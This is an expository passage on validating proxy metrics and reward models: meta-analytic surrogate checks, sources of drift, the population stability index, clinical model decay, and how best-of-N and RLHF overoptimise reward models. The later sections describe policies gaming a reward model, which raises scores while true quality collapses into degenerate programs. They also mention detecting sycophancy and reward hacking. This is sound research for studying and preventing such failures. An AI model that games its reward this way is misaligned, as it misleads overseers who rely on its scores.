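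The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks. Combined with the precision and recall, it implies that only about 10% of arms merited a launch, so never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day decision about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also describe the 95% as agreement on statistical conclusions, but that doesn't fit their other figures. About 86.5% of the index's estimates were not significant, compared with 79% of the direct ones, so the two could have agreed on significance in at most 92.5% of cases.

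The set-up also made the 14-day and 63-day estimates more likely to agree. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both estimates came from the same members, so a lucky draw of members would raise both. A reward model's score is not part of the true outcome, so the support company shouldn't expect to match Netflix's result.

Shorter tests may be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the good changes, because they allow more tests to be run. Zhang and colleagues calculate that about 53% more tests would make up for the lower recall, and that cutting tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones and that their effects are additive.

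### Regressing effects on effects

Instead of assuming that the score carries the whole effect, the company can check how the two effects went together in past experiments. This is the meta-analytic approach of Buyse and colleagues. For each past experiment i, an analyst estimates the effect on the proxy, αᵢ, and the effect on the outcome, βᵢ, then fits a line across experiments:

βᵢ = a + b αᵢ + error

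The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in βᵢ that the line explains, and the trial-level correlation is the correlation between αᵢ and βᵢ. Neither follows from the association among individual patients or tickets.

For example, suppose that a is −1 and b is 0.5, with both effects in percentage points. A change that raises the mean score by six points should then raise the share of solved tickets by two points, while one that raises the score by less than two points should lower the share. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe a related measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the proxy that would support concluding that the outcome improves too. Here it would be more than two points, because the prediction has a margin of error.

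The method needs many experiments, since each supplies only one point on the graph. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, with 1,194 patients in total, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate unit. This gave them 50 units, some with as few as two patients. But every unit compared the same two drug combinations, so even a perfect fit would have been weak evidence about a different drug.

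### Noise in the estimated effects

A less obvious flaw in the regression is that estimated effects can be correlated across experiments when the true effects are not. If chance gives the new version more of the easy tickets, its mean score and its share of solved tickets both rise, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by randomly shuffling the assignments in old experiments, so that every true effect is zero, and plotting the estimated effects, which still show a strong relationship.

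If the true effects have variance V across experiments and the noise has variance N, the same for both measures, then

observed correlation = (V × true correlation + N × noise correlation) / (V + N)

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, illustrate this with simulated data in which V is 0.01, N is 0.02, the true correlation is 0.2 and the noise correlation is 0.7. The formula gives an observed correlation of 0.53. They call the example exaggerated, but in their real experiments many proxies had noise correlations of about 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

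This matters for tracking stability because N shrinks as experiments get larger. If the company doubled the number of tickets per experiment, N would fall to 0.01 and the observed correlation would fall to 0.45. The reward model would seem to have become less predictive even though it hadn't changed.

Analysts can remove the bias by estimating each experiment's noise from the variation among its users. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a hierarchical model, which treats each estimated effect as a true effect plus noise of known size. In the simplest case, the analyst subtracts the noise from the observed covariance and variance. The covariance is then 0.016 − 0.014 = 0.002, and the variance is 0.030 − 0.020 = 0.010. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the true correlation of 0.2.

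Another remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the outcome in the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it does not bias the covariance between the two estimated effects across experiments. It still inflates their variances, so the raw correlation is too low unless the analyst corrects the variances.

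Even a proxy with well-aligned true effects may be too noisy for a small experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore measure a proxy's quality by the correlation between its estimated effect and the outcome's true effect:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance of the proxy's effect / variance of its true effects)

In 307 tests of a recommendation system, the best combination of three proxies reached only 0.30 on held-out tests. If an experiment also measures the outcome, Chou (2026) advises in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that the proxies and the outcome be weighted by their precision and alignment. The outcome's weight should approach 100% as the experiment grows.

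### Two auditing tools from 2026

PROXIMA, which Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, introduces, scores a proxy from 0 to 1 on a set of past experiments:

score = 0.6 × (r + 1)/2 + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

Here r is the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the outcome, and D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall outcome. A proxy no better than chance, with r at 0 and both D and F at 0.5, would score 0.5.

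Amudala's tests are weak evidence for PROXIMA. He made 50 "experiments" by dividing one advertising trial at random, so all 50 tested the same change, and the correlation of 0.42 between effects on the proxy and effects on the true outcome mostly reflects noise. Launch decisions based on the best proxy matched those based on the true outcome in all 50, but always launching would have matched them too. In 30 simulated tests on a video service, the match was 97%, the same as for always launching. PROXIMA also chose the same proxies as plain correlation. Its most useful feature is probably the list of segments in which the proxy and the true outcome moved in opposite directions, although in small segments this will often happen by chance.

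Meta's open-source package *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) checks a proxy at four levels. It tests whether the items with outcome labels represent the population, whether the proxy tracks the outcome for individual items, whether the proxy and the outcome lead to the same aggregate estimate, and whether the relationship holds across domains. A domain can be a period, a country or a type of intervention, so the package treats drift over time the same way as a move to a new market.

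Darmon and colleagues describe six uses at Meta. Four ended with an approved proxy, and these four support about 7,500 experiments a year. In the other two, the checks led Meta to reject every candidate, which kept it from using a personalisation model trained on biased outcomes. Darmon and colleagues also prove that a common statistical correction makes estimates worse when the proxy was already adequate, which is a reason to run the checks before correcting anything.

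### When the next change is of a new kind

All these methods assume that the next experiment resembles the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues formalize this by assuming that true effects are independent draws from one distribution, and they warn that their method may fail where that distribution is changing. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix assessed a new proxy on 123 past tests, chosen because they were similar to the tests the proxy would inform, such as tests of improvements to recommendations.

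A new kind of change can break the relationship because it affects the outcome by a path that the proxy doesn't register:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on proxy + direct effect

Suppose every past experiment at the support desk changed the wording of answers, and the direct effect was always near zero. The trial-level correlation could then be 0.95. But if the next version can also issue refunds, it may solve many more tickets with no change in score, or it may solve fewer if it closes accounts by mistake. The past correlation would not predict either result. Training a policy against the reward model is also a new kind of change, because it favours any behaviour that raises the score.

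The practitioners in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop agreed that a surrogate index works well only within one class of experiment. An index learned from changes to notifications can be badly wrong for changes to ranking, and even for notifications it can go out of date. One participant gave an example of how people break the relationship an index relies on. If activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, a team can raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days.

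Most workshop participants thought that effects rarely reverse sign between the short and the long run, but they named exceptions, including changes to content quality. Facebook once turned off some of its quality rules for a random group of users. The rules against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements had the largest effect. After a month, the users in this group were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. The participants' view is informed opinion, and Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

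A company can at least calculate how large a direct effect would overturn its decision. In the example with warmer replies, the index forecast a gain of eight points, which would be cancelled if the solve rate among answers with the same score fell by eight points on average. The actual fall was 20 points among high-scoring answers and zero among the rest, or 14 on average. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) develops this idea by generating many possible relationships between surrogate and outcome around the one in an earlier study, then counting how often the new treatment would do harm. The decision is fairly safe if harm appears only under relationships very unlike the old one, but someone still has to judge how different the new study could plausibly be.

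### What a dated record can show

To study whether a reward model stays predictive of the effects of changes, the company needs a record of its experiments. Each entry should have the date, the kind of change, the versions of the assistant and the reward model, the estimated effects on the reward and the outcome, and the variances and covariance of the noise in those estimates. An analyst can then forecast each experiment's effect on the outcome from earlier experiments only, and check whether the forecast errors grow over time. Grouping the errors by kind of change helps to separate a decline in the reward model's predictiveness from a shift in what the company is testing.

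Such records are usually short. The largest platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, but Sigerson and colleagues report that many organisations have too few relevant long-run experiments to learn a surrogate index from experiments alone. One of Darmon and colleagues' case studies used 22 experiments to validate a proxy for a long-term outcome. Arms that share a control group also share its noise, so Netflix's 1,098 arms are closer to 200 independent observations. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects, especially obviously harmful ones, which leaves little evidence about how the proxy behaves when a change does serious damage.

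More users per experiment would make each estimated effect more precise but wouldn't add points to the regression. With 20 independent experiments and a trial-level correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87, even if every effect is known exactly. If the correlation was 0.7 in the first ten experiments, it would have to be below about −0.18 in the last ten for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

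## What can change between two periods

Most companies have far more labelled items than independent experiments, so they usually check a proxy by comparing its accuracy, AUC or calibration in two periods. A difference need not mean that the proxy has become worse. The data for one ticket are the request x, the assistant's answer a, the score s and the recorded outcome y. Their joint distribution is a product of four factors:

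P(x, a, s, y) = P(x) × P(a | x) × P(s | x, a) × P(y | x, a, s)

P(x) describes the requests that customers send, P(a | x) the policy, and P(s | x, a) the reward model, which stays fixed as long as the company uses the same version. P(y | x, a, s) describes what becomes of the ticket and how the company records it. Four kinds of change can then affect the proxy's measured validity:

- The mix of items changes when customers send different requests or the policy writes different answers, while score and outcome keep the same relation within each type of item.
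- The relation between score and outcome changes when items of the same type and score succeed more or less often than before. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift.
- The base rate changes when the overall share of successes rises or falls. In the pure case, successes have the same spread of scores as before, and so do failures.
- The definition or measurement of the outcome changes when the company records the same events differently.

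Several of these changes often happen together. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, a paper on hospital risk models, lists changing outcome rates, evolving clinical practice and more accurate measurement as causes of drift.

### The mix of items

Suppose a reward model picks the better of two answers 90% of the time on easy tickets and 60% of the time on hard ones, in every quarter. In quarter 1, 80% of tickets are easy, but by quarter 4 only 50% are. Pooled accuracy is then

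quarter 1: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

quarter 4: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%

The company does get worse choices in quarter 4, but the reward model is as good as ever on both types of ticket.

A change in the mix of tickets can also hide a decline in the reward model's accuracy. If accuracy fell from 90% to 87% on easy tickets and from 60% to 55% on hard ones, while the share of easy tickets rose from 50% to 90%, overall accuracy would rise from 75% to about 84%.

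Calibration is less sensitive to the mix. If scores match solve rates within every type of ticket, they also match in any combination of types, so the calibration gap stays at zero. AUC can still change, because it depends on how well the scores separate solved from unsolved tickets across the whole mix.

The remedy is to compare the periods at a fixed mix. An analyst gives each item the weight

weight = share of its type in the fixed mix / share of its type among the current labels

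If the fixed mix is quarter 1's, easy tickets in quarter 4 get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and hard tickets get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted accuracy is 84%, the same as in quarter 1. For AUC, the analyst weights each pair of tickets by the product of their weights.

The choice of mix affects the measured decline when accuracy changes by different amounts for different ticket types. If accuracy on hard tickets had fallen to 50%, the decline would be two points at the quarter 1 mix and five at the quarter 4 mix. The quarter 4 figure is more relevant to current customers. Either mix is defensible, but the company should choose one before it looks at the results.

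Reweighting becomes imprecise when an important ticket type is rare among the current labels. If only 10 of the 1,000 labels in quarter 4 came from easy tickets, the standard error of the weighted accuracy would be about 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the labels were split evenly.

A ticket type that didn't exist in quarter 1 is a bigger problem, because its weight is zero. Suppose a fifth of the tickets in quarter 4 concern a new product, and the reward model chooses between answers to them at random. The weighted accuracy would still be 84%, so the company has to report accuracy on new types separately. It also can't reweight to a mix that includes a type with no current labels.

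Reweighting also corrects only for changes in the mix of recorded types. It would miss changes within a type, such as "hard" tickets becoming harder. If the types are based only on requests, it would also miss a new policy answering the same requests differently, as happens when developers train the policy against the reward model.

### Changes in relation, base rate and measurement

Suppose an update to the company's product breaks a standard fix. The assistant still recommends the fix and the reward model still scores it 0.9, but customers come back with their problem unsolved. Both AUC and the calibration gap get worse, although the requests, answers and scores look the same. If the solve rate fell by a similar amount at every score, the calibration gap would grow while AUC might barely change.

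The relation between the proxy and the true outcome can also change because the proxy's inputs change meaning. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring. A bank's model counts recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk, and a new lender then checks every customer's record for marketing. This adds one enquiry to each record, so the model rates every customer as riskier even though their actual risk hasn't changed.

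A pure change in the base rate has a more predictable effect. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes AUC as unaffected by how common the outcome is. That holds if solved and unsolved tickets each keep their old spread of scores, because AUC compares one group with the other regardless of their sizes. Calibration does change, since the odds of success at every score move by the same factor:

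new odds at score s = old odds at score s × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If the share of solved tickets falls from 70% to 66%, this factor is 0.83. A ticket with a score of 0.80 then has a 77% chance of being solved. The calibration intercept falls by 0.18, and the slope stays the same.

The base rate matters even more for a safety monitor. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, 67% of the flagged outputs are bad. If only 10 are bad, that share falls to 15%, even though the monitor is just as good at telling bad outputs from good ones.

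Changes in measurement can look exactly like decay. Take the new button for reopening tickets, and suppose that 10% of the customers whose problem was solved press it for some unrelated reason. Out of 1,000 tickets, 700 are truly solved, but the company records only 630 as solved. The other 370 include 70 that the assistant did solve. If the 70 are a random selection, then

recorded AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (share truly solved among "solved" − share truly solved among "unsolved")

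This gives 0.5 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.74. The button would lower AUC from 0.80 to 0.74 even if the reward model and the answers stayed the same. Replacing a judge that supplies the outcome labels can have a similar effect.

| What changes, with the rest fixed | AUC | Calibration gap | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of items | Usually moves | Stays at zero if each type is calibrated | Usually moves |
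| Relation between score and outcome | Usually moves | Usually moves | Stays the same if the inputs do |
| Base rate, in the pure case | Stays the same | Moves | Moves if the score is predictive |
| Definition or measurement of the outcome | Usually moves | Usually moves | Stays the same |

At the support desk, the mean score rose while AUC and the share of solved tickets fell. The table helps to narrow down the causes. A pure fall in the base rate would have lowered the mean score and left AUC unchanged. The new button would explain the lower AUC but not the higher scores. A change of mix could explain all three changes only if the reward model was already miscalibrated on some types of ticket in quarter 1, with errors that cancelled out. Otherwise, leaving sampling error aside, the requests or answers changed, and so did the relationship between scores and outcomes.

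### The population stability index

Banks often have to wait a year to learn whether a customer defaults. Meanwhile they check whether current applicants resemble those on whom they built the model, usually with the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of items in group j when the bank built the model, and Pⱼ is the share now. The groups can be types of item or ranges of an input or score. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. When the share of easy tickets falls from 80% to 50%, PSI is

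(0.5 − 0.8) × ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.42

This is well above 0.25, although the reward model hasn't changed on either type of ticket.

Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that the rule of thumb ignores sample size and the number of groups. With ten equal groups and 100 items, PSI exceeds about 0.17 in 5% of samples even when nothing has changed. With 10,000 items, that threshold is 0.0017. PSI is also infinite if a group appears in only one of the two periods, so a single ticket of a new type makes it unusable.

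Significance tests have the opposite fault in large samples, where they can flag very small changes. In an example with 100,000 customers, the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, while PSI is 0.0001. The overlap, Σ min(qⱼ, Pⱼ), is easier to interpret. For the easy and hard tickets it is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the two mixes have 70% in common.

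Monitoring only the average score is even riskier. If one input shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average can stay the same while the population changes.

### Why inputs and scores are not enough

PSI needs no outcome labels, which makes it tempting as a test of whether a proxy still works. It can't serve as one, and neither can any other drift test that uses only inputs or scores. The argument has five steps:

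1. The result of such a test depends only on the requests, answers and scores.
2. Predictive validity depends on how outcomes vary with the scores.
3. The same requests, answers and scores are compatible with many relations between score and outcome, including none at all.
4. The test therefore raises an alarm equally often whether the proxy predicts well or not at all.
5. So, without a further assumption, a test that finds no drift is no evidence that the proxy still predicts, and an alarm is no evidence that it has stopped.

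Suppose half of all tickets score 0.8 and half score 0.4 in two consecutive quarters. In the first quarter, the assistant solves 80% of the high-scoring tickets and 40% of the low-scoring ones. In the second, it solves 60% of each. AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.50, but PSI is zero because the distribution of scores is the same. The overall solve rate is also 60% in both quarters.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe banking models that predict whether customers in arrears will repay. Inflation or higher interest rates can leave those customers less able to pay before any of the models' inputs change.

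The company can estimate validity from input data if it assumes covariate shift, which means that the relation between score and outcome stays the same within every type of item and that the old labels include every type that now occurs. It could then combine the quarter 1 accuracies of 90% and 60% with the quarter 4 mix and correctly predict a pooled accuracy of 75% without new labels. But this method assumes that the relation has not changed, which is what the company needs to verify.

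An alternative is to assume that only the base rate has changed, which is called label shift. Suppose 80% of solved tickets and 30% of unsolved ones get a high score. If the share of high scores falls from 65% to 60%, the solve rate must have fallen from 70% to 60%, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. At the support desk, where scores rose, this reasoning would have led the company to infer that the assistant was solving more tickets when it was solving fewer.

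Any assumption the company makes here is about outcomes, so the company can test it only with outcome labels. Input drift is still useful as an early warning of where to collect those labels.

### Clinical models that kept their ranking

Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models to predict hospital-acquired acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using data from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so if a model had kept predicting the original average, its predictions would have ended up about a quarter too high on average.

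The base rate probably wasn't the only thing that changed. The patients became older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer, which I would expect to raise the risk. If so, patients with the same recorded characteristics must have become less likely to suffer the injury. The models also drifted by different amounts, although the fall in the base rate was the same for all of them. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions did, and that the models diverged when the associations between predictors and outcome changed. In a parallel set of models for death within 30 days of admission, changes in the mix of patients affected random forests, neural networks and one type of penalised regression less than the other models.

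In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. The organisation did not change the models or their decision thresholds.

| System | AUC: validation, first six months, later | Calibration slope: same periods |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
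| Diagnosis from laboratory data | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For deterioration and sepsis, the slope fell clearly within six months, while the changes in AUC were within sampling error. A change in the base rate alone would not have changed the slope. AUC fell by 0.07 in the system that used scans, more than in any other system, so ranking can also get worse over time.

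Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that need no outcome labels. Missing inputs were associated with a lower calibration slope in all four systems, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.42, compared with −0.03 to −0.06 for shifts in patient demographics. The organisation could count missing inputs immediately, whereas outcomes took from a day to eight weeks to arrive. This supports monitoring the input data, but the evidence is an association in four anonymised systems, and finding it still required outcome labels.

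### A prediction that failed five days later

Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report a sharper collapse in a genetics experiment in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They use the term "supervision drift" for a change in the relation between the inputs and a training label that is itself a proxy. Their data came from human cells with Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA. Each of the 251,955 items was a transcript (one kind of RNA molecule), and the inputs measured how abundant it was. As the label, they used a response score computed once from the difference between day 7 and day 2 in one cell line.

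A linear model trained on day 2 data from that cell line had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the label on held-out transcripts. A model trained on a different cell line at day 2 still reached 0.40. But when Shoeibi and colleagues tested the first model on measurements from day 7, the correlation fell to 0.01 and its predictions were worse than always guessing the mean. More flexible models also failed on the day 7 data.

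Factors other than the passage of time could also be causes. The label subtracts the day 2 level, so a transcript that happened to measure high on day 2 tends to get a low label, and a model can exploit this in day 2 data from the same cells. The laboratory method also changed, from messenger RNA sequencing for both day 2 samples to total RNA sequencing with far fewer reads for the day 7 sample.

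Shoeibi and colleagues tried to rule out leakage by recomputing the labels from a separate set of transcripts. The correlation fell to 0.21 within day 2, −0.21 between cell lines and 0.06 over time. They regard this as the same pattern, but transfer now fails across cell lines as well as over time. The experiment does show that a model can predict held-out items from one period well and have no accuracy in the next, but it is weak evidence that the true relation changed in five days.

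### Labels that no longer fit the model's answers

Labels can also go out of date when the policy changes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added "observer" role, which answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The training labels described answers from the original assistant. Because the two roles share weights, training the observer can also change the assistant, so the researchers included extra training to keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

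The assistant changed anyway. The researchers took 120 training prompts, sampled five new answers to each from the assistant, and checked the old labels against them in 3,000 judgements. Only 70% of the labels that predicted the assistant's behaviour still applied, and only 34% of those that explained a particular answer. Some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation, since even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. The new answers were also shorter, and 48% of the explanatory labels failed on very short answers, compared with 16% on answers of normal length.

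The observer remained useful even though the old labels were out of date. When the researchers collected and labelled new answers from the changed assistant, the observer's average AUC for detecting behaviour such as sycophancy and reward hacking was 0.899, compared with 0.907 on the original assistant. Scoring it against the old labels would have confused the observer's errors with labels for answers the assistant no longer gave.

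## How optimising against a proxy erodes its predictive power

A reward model can lose predictive power even if customers, products and outcome definitions all stay the same, because using its scores changes the answers it has to score. When the support company sends the highest-scoring of several drafts, or trains its assistant to earn higher scores, it favours both good answers and answers that the reward model overrates. Predictive power falls first because selection picks out overrated answers, and then because training moves the assistant towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from.

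### Errors among the high scores

Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality plus an independent error. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is probably better than average, but its error is probably positive too. The more candidates there are, the larger the winner's error is likely to be.

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out how best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, erodes a proxy's predictive power. They assume that an answer's proxy score P and gold reward G are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

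1. For such variables, G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z, where Z is noise with mean 0 that is independent of P.
2. The choice of answer depends only on the values of P, so it carries no information about Z. The chosen answer's Z still averages zero.
3. The expected gold reward of the chosen answer is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of N proxy scores.

The third column below applies this result with ρ = 0.5. The last column adds a flaw to the proxy, explained further down.

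| N | Mean proxy score of the chosen answer | Mean gold reward | Mean gold reward if 1 answer in 1,000 fools the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.04 |

A perfect proxy would reach a gold reward of 1.03 with four candidates, while this one needs about 31. The proxy also predicts less well among the answers it has chosen, which is another case of range restriction. At N = 100, the winning scores are close together, so their correlation with the gold reward is only about 0.24.

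Calibrating the scores would stop the company from overestimating its gains, though they would still be half those of a perfect proxy. If the company replaced each score P with ρP, its best forecast of G, the mean score of the chosen answers would match their mean gold reward at every N. This works only if the scores are calibrated among answers to the same request, because the company chooses among those answers.

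In this model, more selection never lowers the expected gold reward. A larger N reaches further into the tail of the same distribution, where expected gold reward still rises linearly with score. Gains slow because the expected maximum score grows only roughly as √(2 ln N).

### Why the true outcome can fall

The true outcome can fall only if some of the very highest scores belong to bad answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 promises a refund that the company doesn't offer, and the reward model always gives it the top score even though its gold reward is −1. Such an answer hardly ever appears among four candidates, but at least one appears among 1,000 candidates 63% of the time and is then always selected, which causes the collapse in the last column of the table.

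Training can do more damage than selection because it makes the bad answer more common. If an assistant initially promised a refund in about one in 1,000 answers, and each round of training doubled the odds of that promise, it would make one in about half of its answers after ten rounds.

Reddy and Karmakar found both patterns when selecting short computer programs. The gold reward was the fraction of test cases a program passed. The proxy was a linear model, fitted to 1,000 labelled random programs, that only counted a program's instructions. With one candidate, the mean gold reward was 0.079. Selecting the best of 2,048 candidates by running them raised it to 0.831. Selecting by the proxy raised the gold reward until about 512 candidates, after which it fell to 0.104.

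In a richer programming language with about ten billion possible programs, the gold reward levelled off instead under a similar proxy, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096. Under a stronger proxy, whose correlation with the gold reward was about 0.77 on held-out programs, the gold reward kept rising throughout. The gold reward therefore does not always decline, at least with a few thousand candidates.

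The effect was milder with language-model judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for 60 coding problems and judged them without running them. The programs it chose had 84% of the best candidate's gold reward when it picked from two candidates, but 73% when it picked from 32. For a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share went from 86% to 82%, which was not a significant change. The errors occurred without deliberate deception. On 13% of the problems where programs differed in quality, the weaker judge gave at least 0.8 to a program whose true score was 0.2 or less.

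### Gold-reward experiments in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this process from start to finish. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward because human labels would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold reward.

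They plotted the gold reward against the distance from the starting policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to write that answer. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as its square root. For best-of-N selection the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so N = 1,000 gives 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. With the gold reward set to zero at the start, these curves fitted well:

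best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gains and β the rate at which they erode. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero when d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to N = 60,000.

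Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains eroded more slowly. More training labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies didn't overoptimise any sooner; policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same distance.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-N did for the same gain. A developer therefore can't use a distance that was safe for best-of-N as the limit for a reinforcement learning run. Adding a KL divergence penalty to the reward had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

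The two stages correspond to two forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, optimisation selects for noise in the proxy, which slows the gains. In the extremal form, optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data, where the proxy's relation to quality no longer holds. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to the extremal form, since regressional noise could not have caused it.

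A synthetic gold reward leaves out any gap between human labels and what people want. A rater may prefer an answer that only looks correct, for example, and a policy can exploit that too. The gold model and its proxies also shared an architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a real user. And the policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. The shape of the curves is good evidence for the mechanism, but the coefficients are little help in predicting when a current model would start to decline.

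### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The standard remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a distance d across k such rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold reward, if the coefficients stayed constant and distances added up. By this formula, going from one round to two adds more than twice as much gold reward as going from three to four.

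In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model fitted to human preferences. In each round, a gold model with seven billion parameters labelled answers to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Most methods had eight repetitions.

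In the first round, the gold reward fell sharply to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each time stayed above zero even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every method.

The best method combined the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy each time. Some of its advantage must come from having four times as many labels. But training on only the latest 1,000 labels also clearly beat the first round, so fresh labels helped even when their number stayed the same.

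Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. Once the policy had overoptimised, it didn't recover, and its mean gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds, despite new reward models. The experiment doesn't directly test the 2022 formula, which divides a fixed total distance among the rounds, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round. But the result suggests that a developer who detects overoptimisation late should return to an earlier policy as well as retrain the reward model.

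### A frozen reward model and its refitted twin

Reddy and Karmakar tested the same remedy within a single training run, using real test results as the true outcome. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Python problems for 400 steps each. The method was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Only the reward differed between the copies:

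- a frozen reward model, fitted once to 1,600 test results from the starting policy
- the same reward model, refitted every 25 steps on test results for 10% of the new programs
- the same model, refitted equally often on an equal number of labels from a language-model judge
- the test results themselves.

They recorded the test results for every program in all four runs, so the true outcome was known throughout. The figures below are averages over the last 25 steps, except for the peak.

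| Reward | Mean score | Mean true outcome | Peak true outcome | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 | +0.552 |
| Refitted on judge labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 | +0.241 |
| Refitted on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 | +0.131 |
| Test results | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 | 0.000 |

Under the frozen reward model, the mean score rose from 0.442 to 0.615 while the true outcome fell by 90% from its peak. The policy ended up writing degenerate programs of about 17 tokens, compared with about 44 for the copy whose reward model was refitted on test results. A developer who saw only the score would have chosen the nearly useless final policy over one that worked.

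Refitting the reward model on test results preserved more than six times as much true reward as freezing it. Refitting on judge labels preserved less than refitting on test results, probably because the judge is also a proxy and the reward model learned its errors. The judge's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average.

The frozen run's collapse is too large to dismiss, but the smaller differences between runs are weak evidence. Each reward was tested in only one run, and the reward model was deliberately crude, a linear model of the code's surface features and syntax. Even the copy trained directly on test results ended a third below its peak, so something other than the reward model caused part of every decline. The peaks are also somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy averages.

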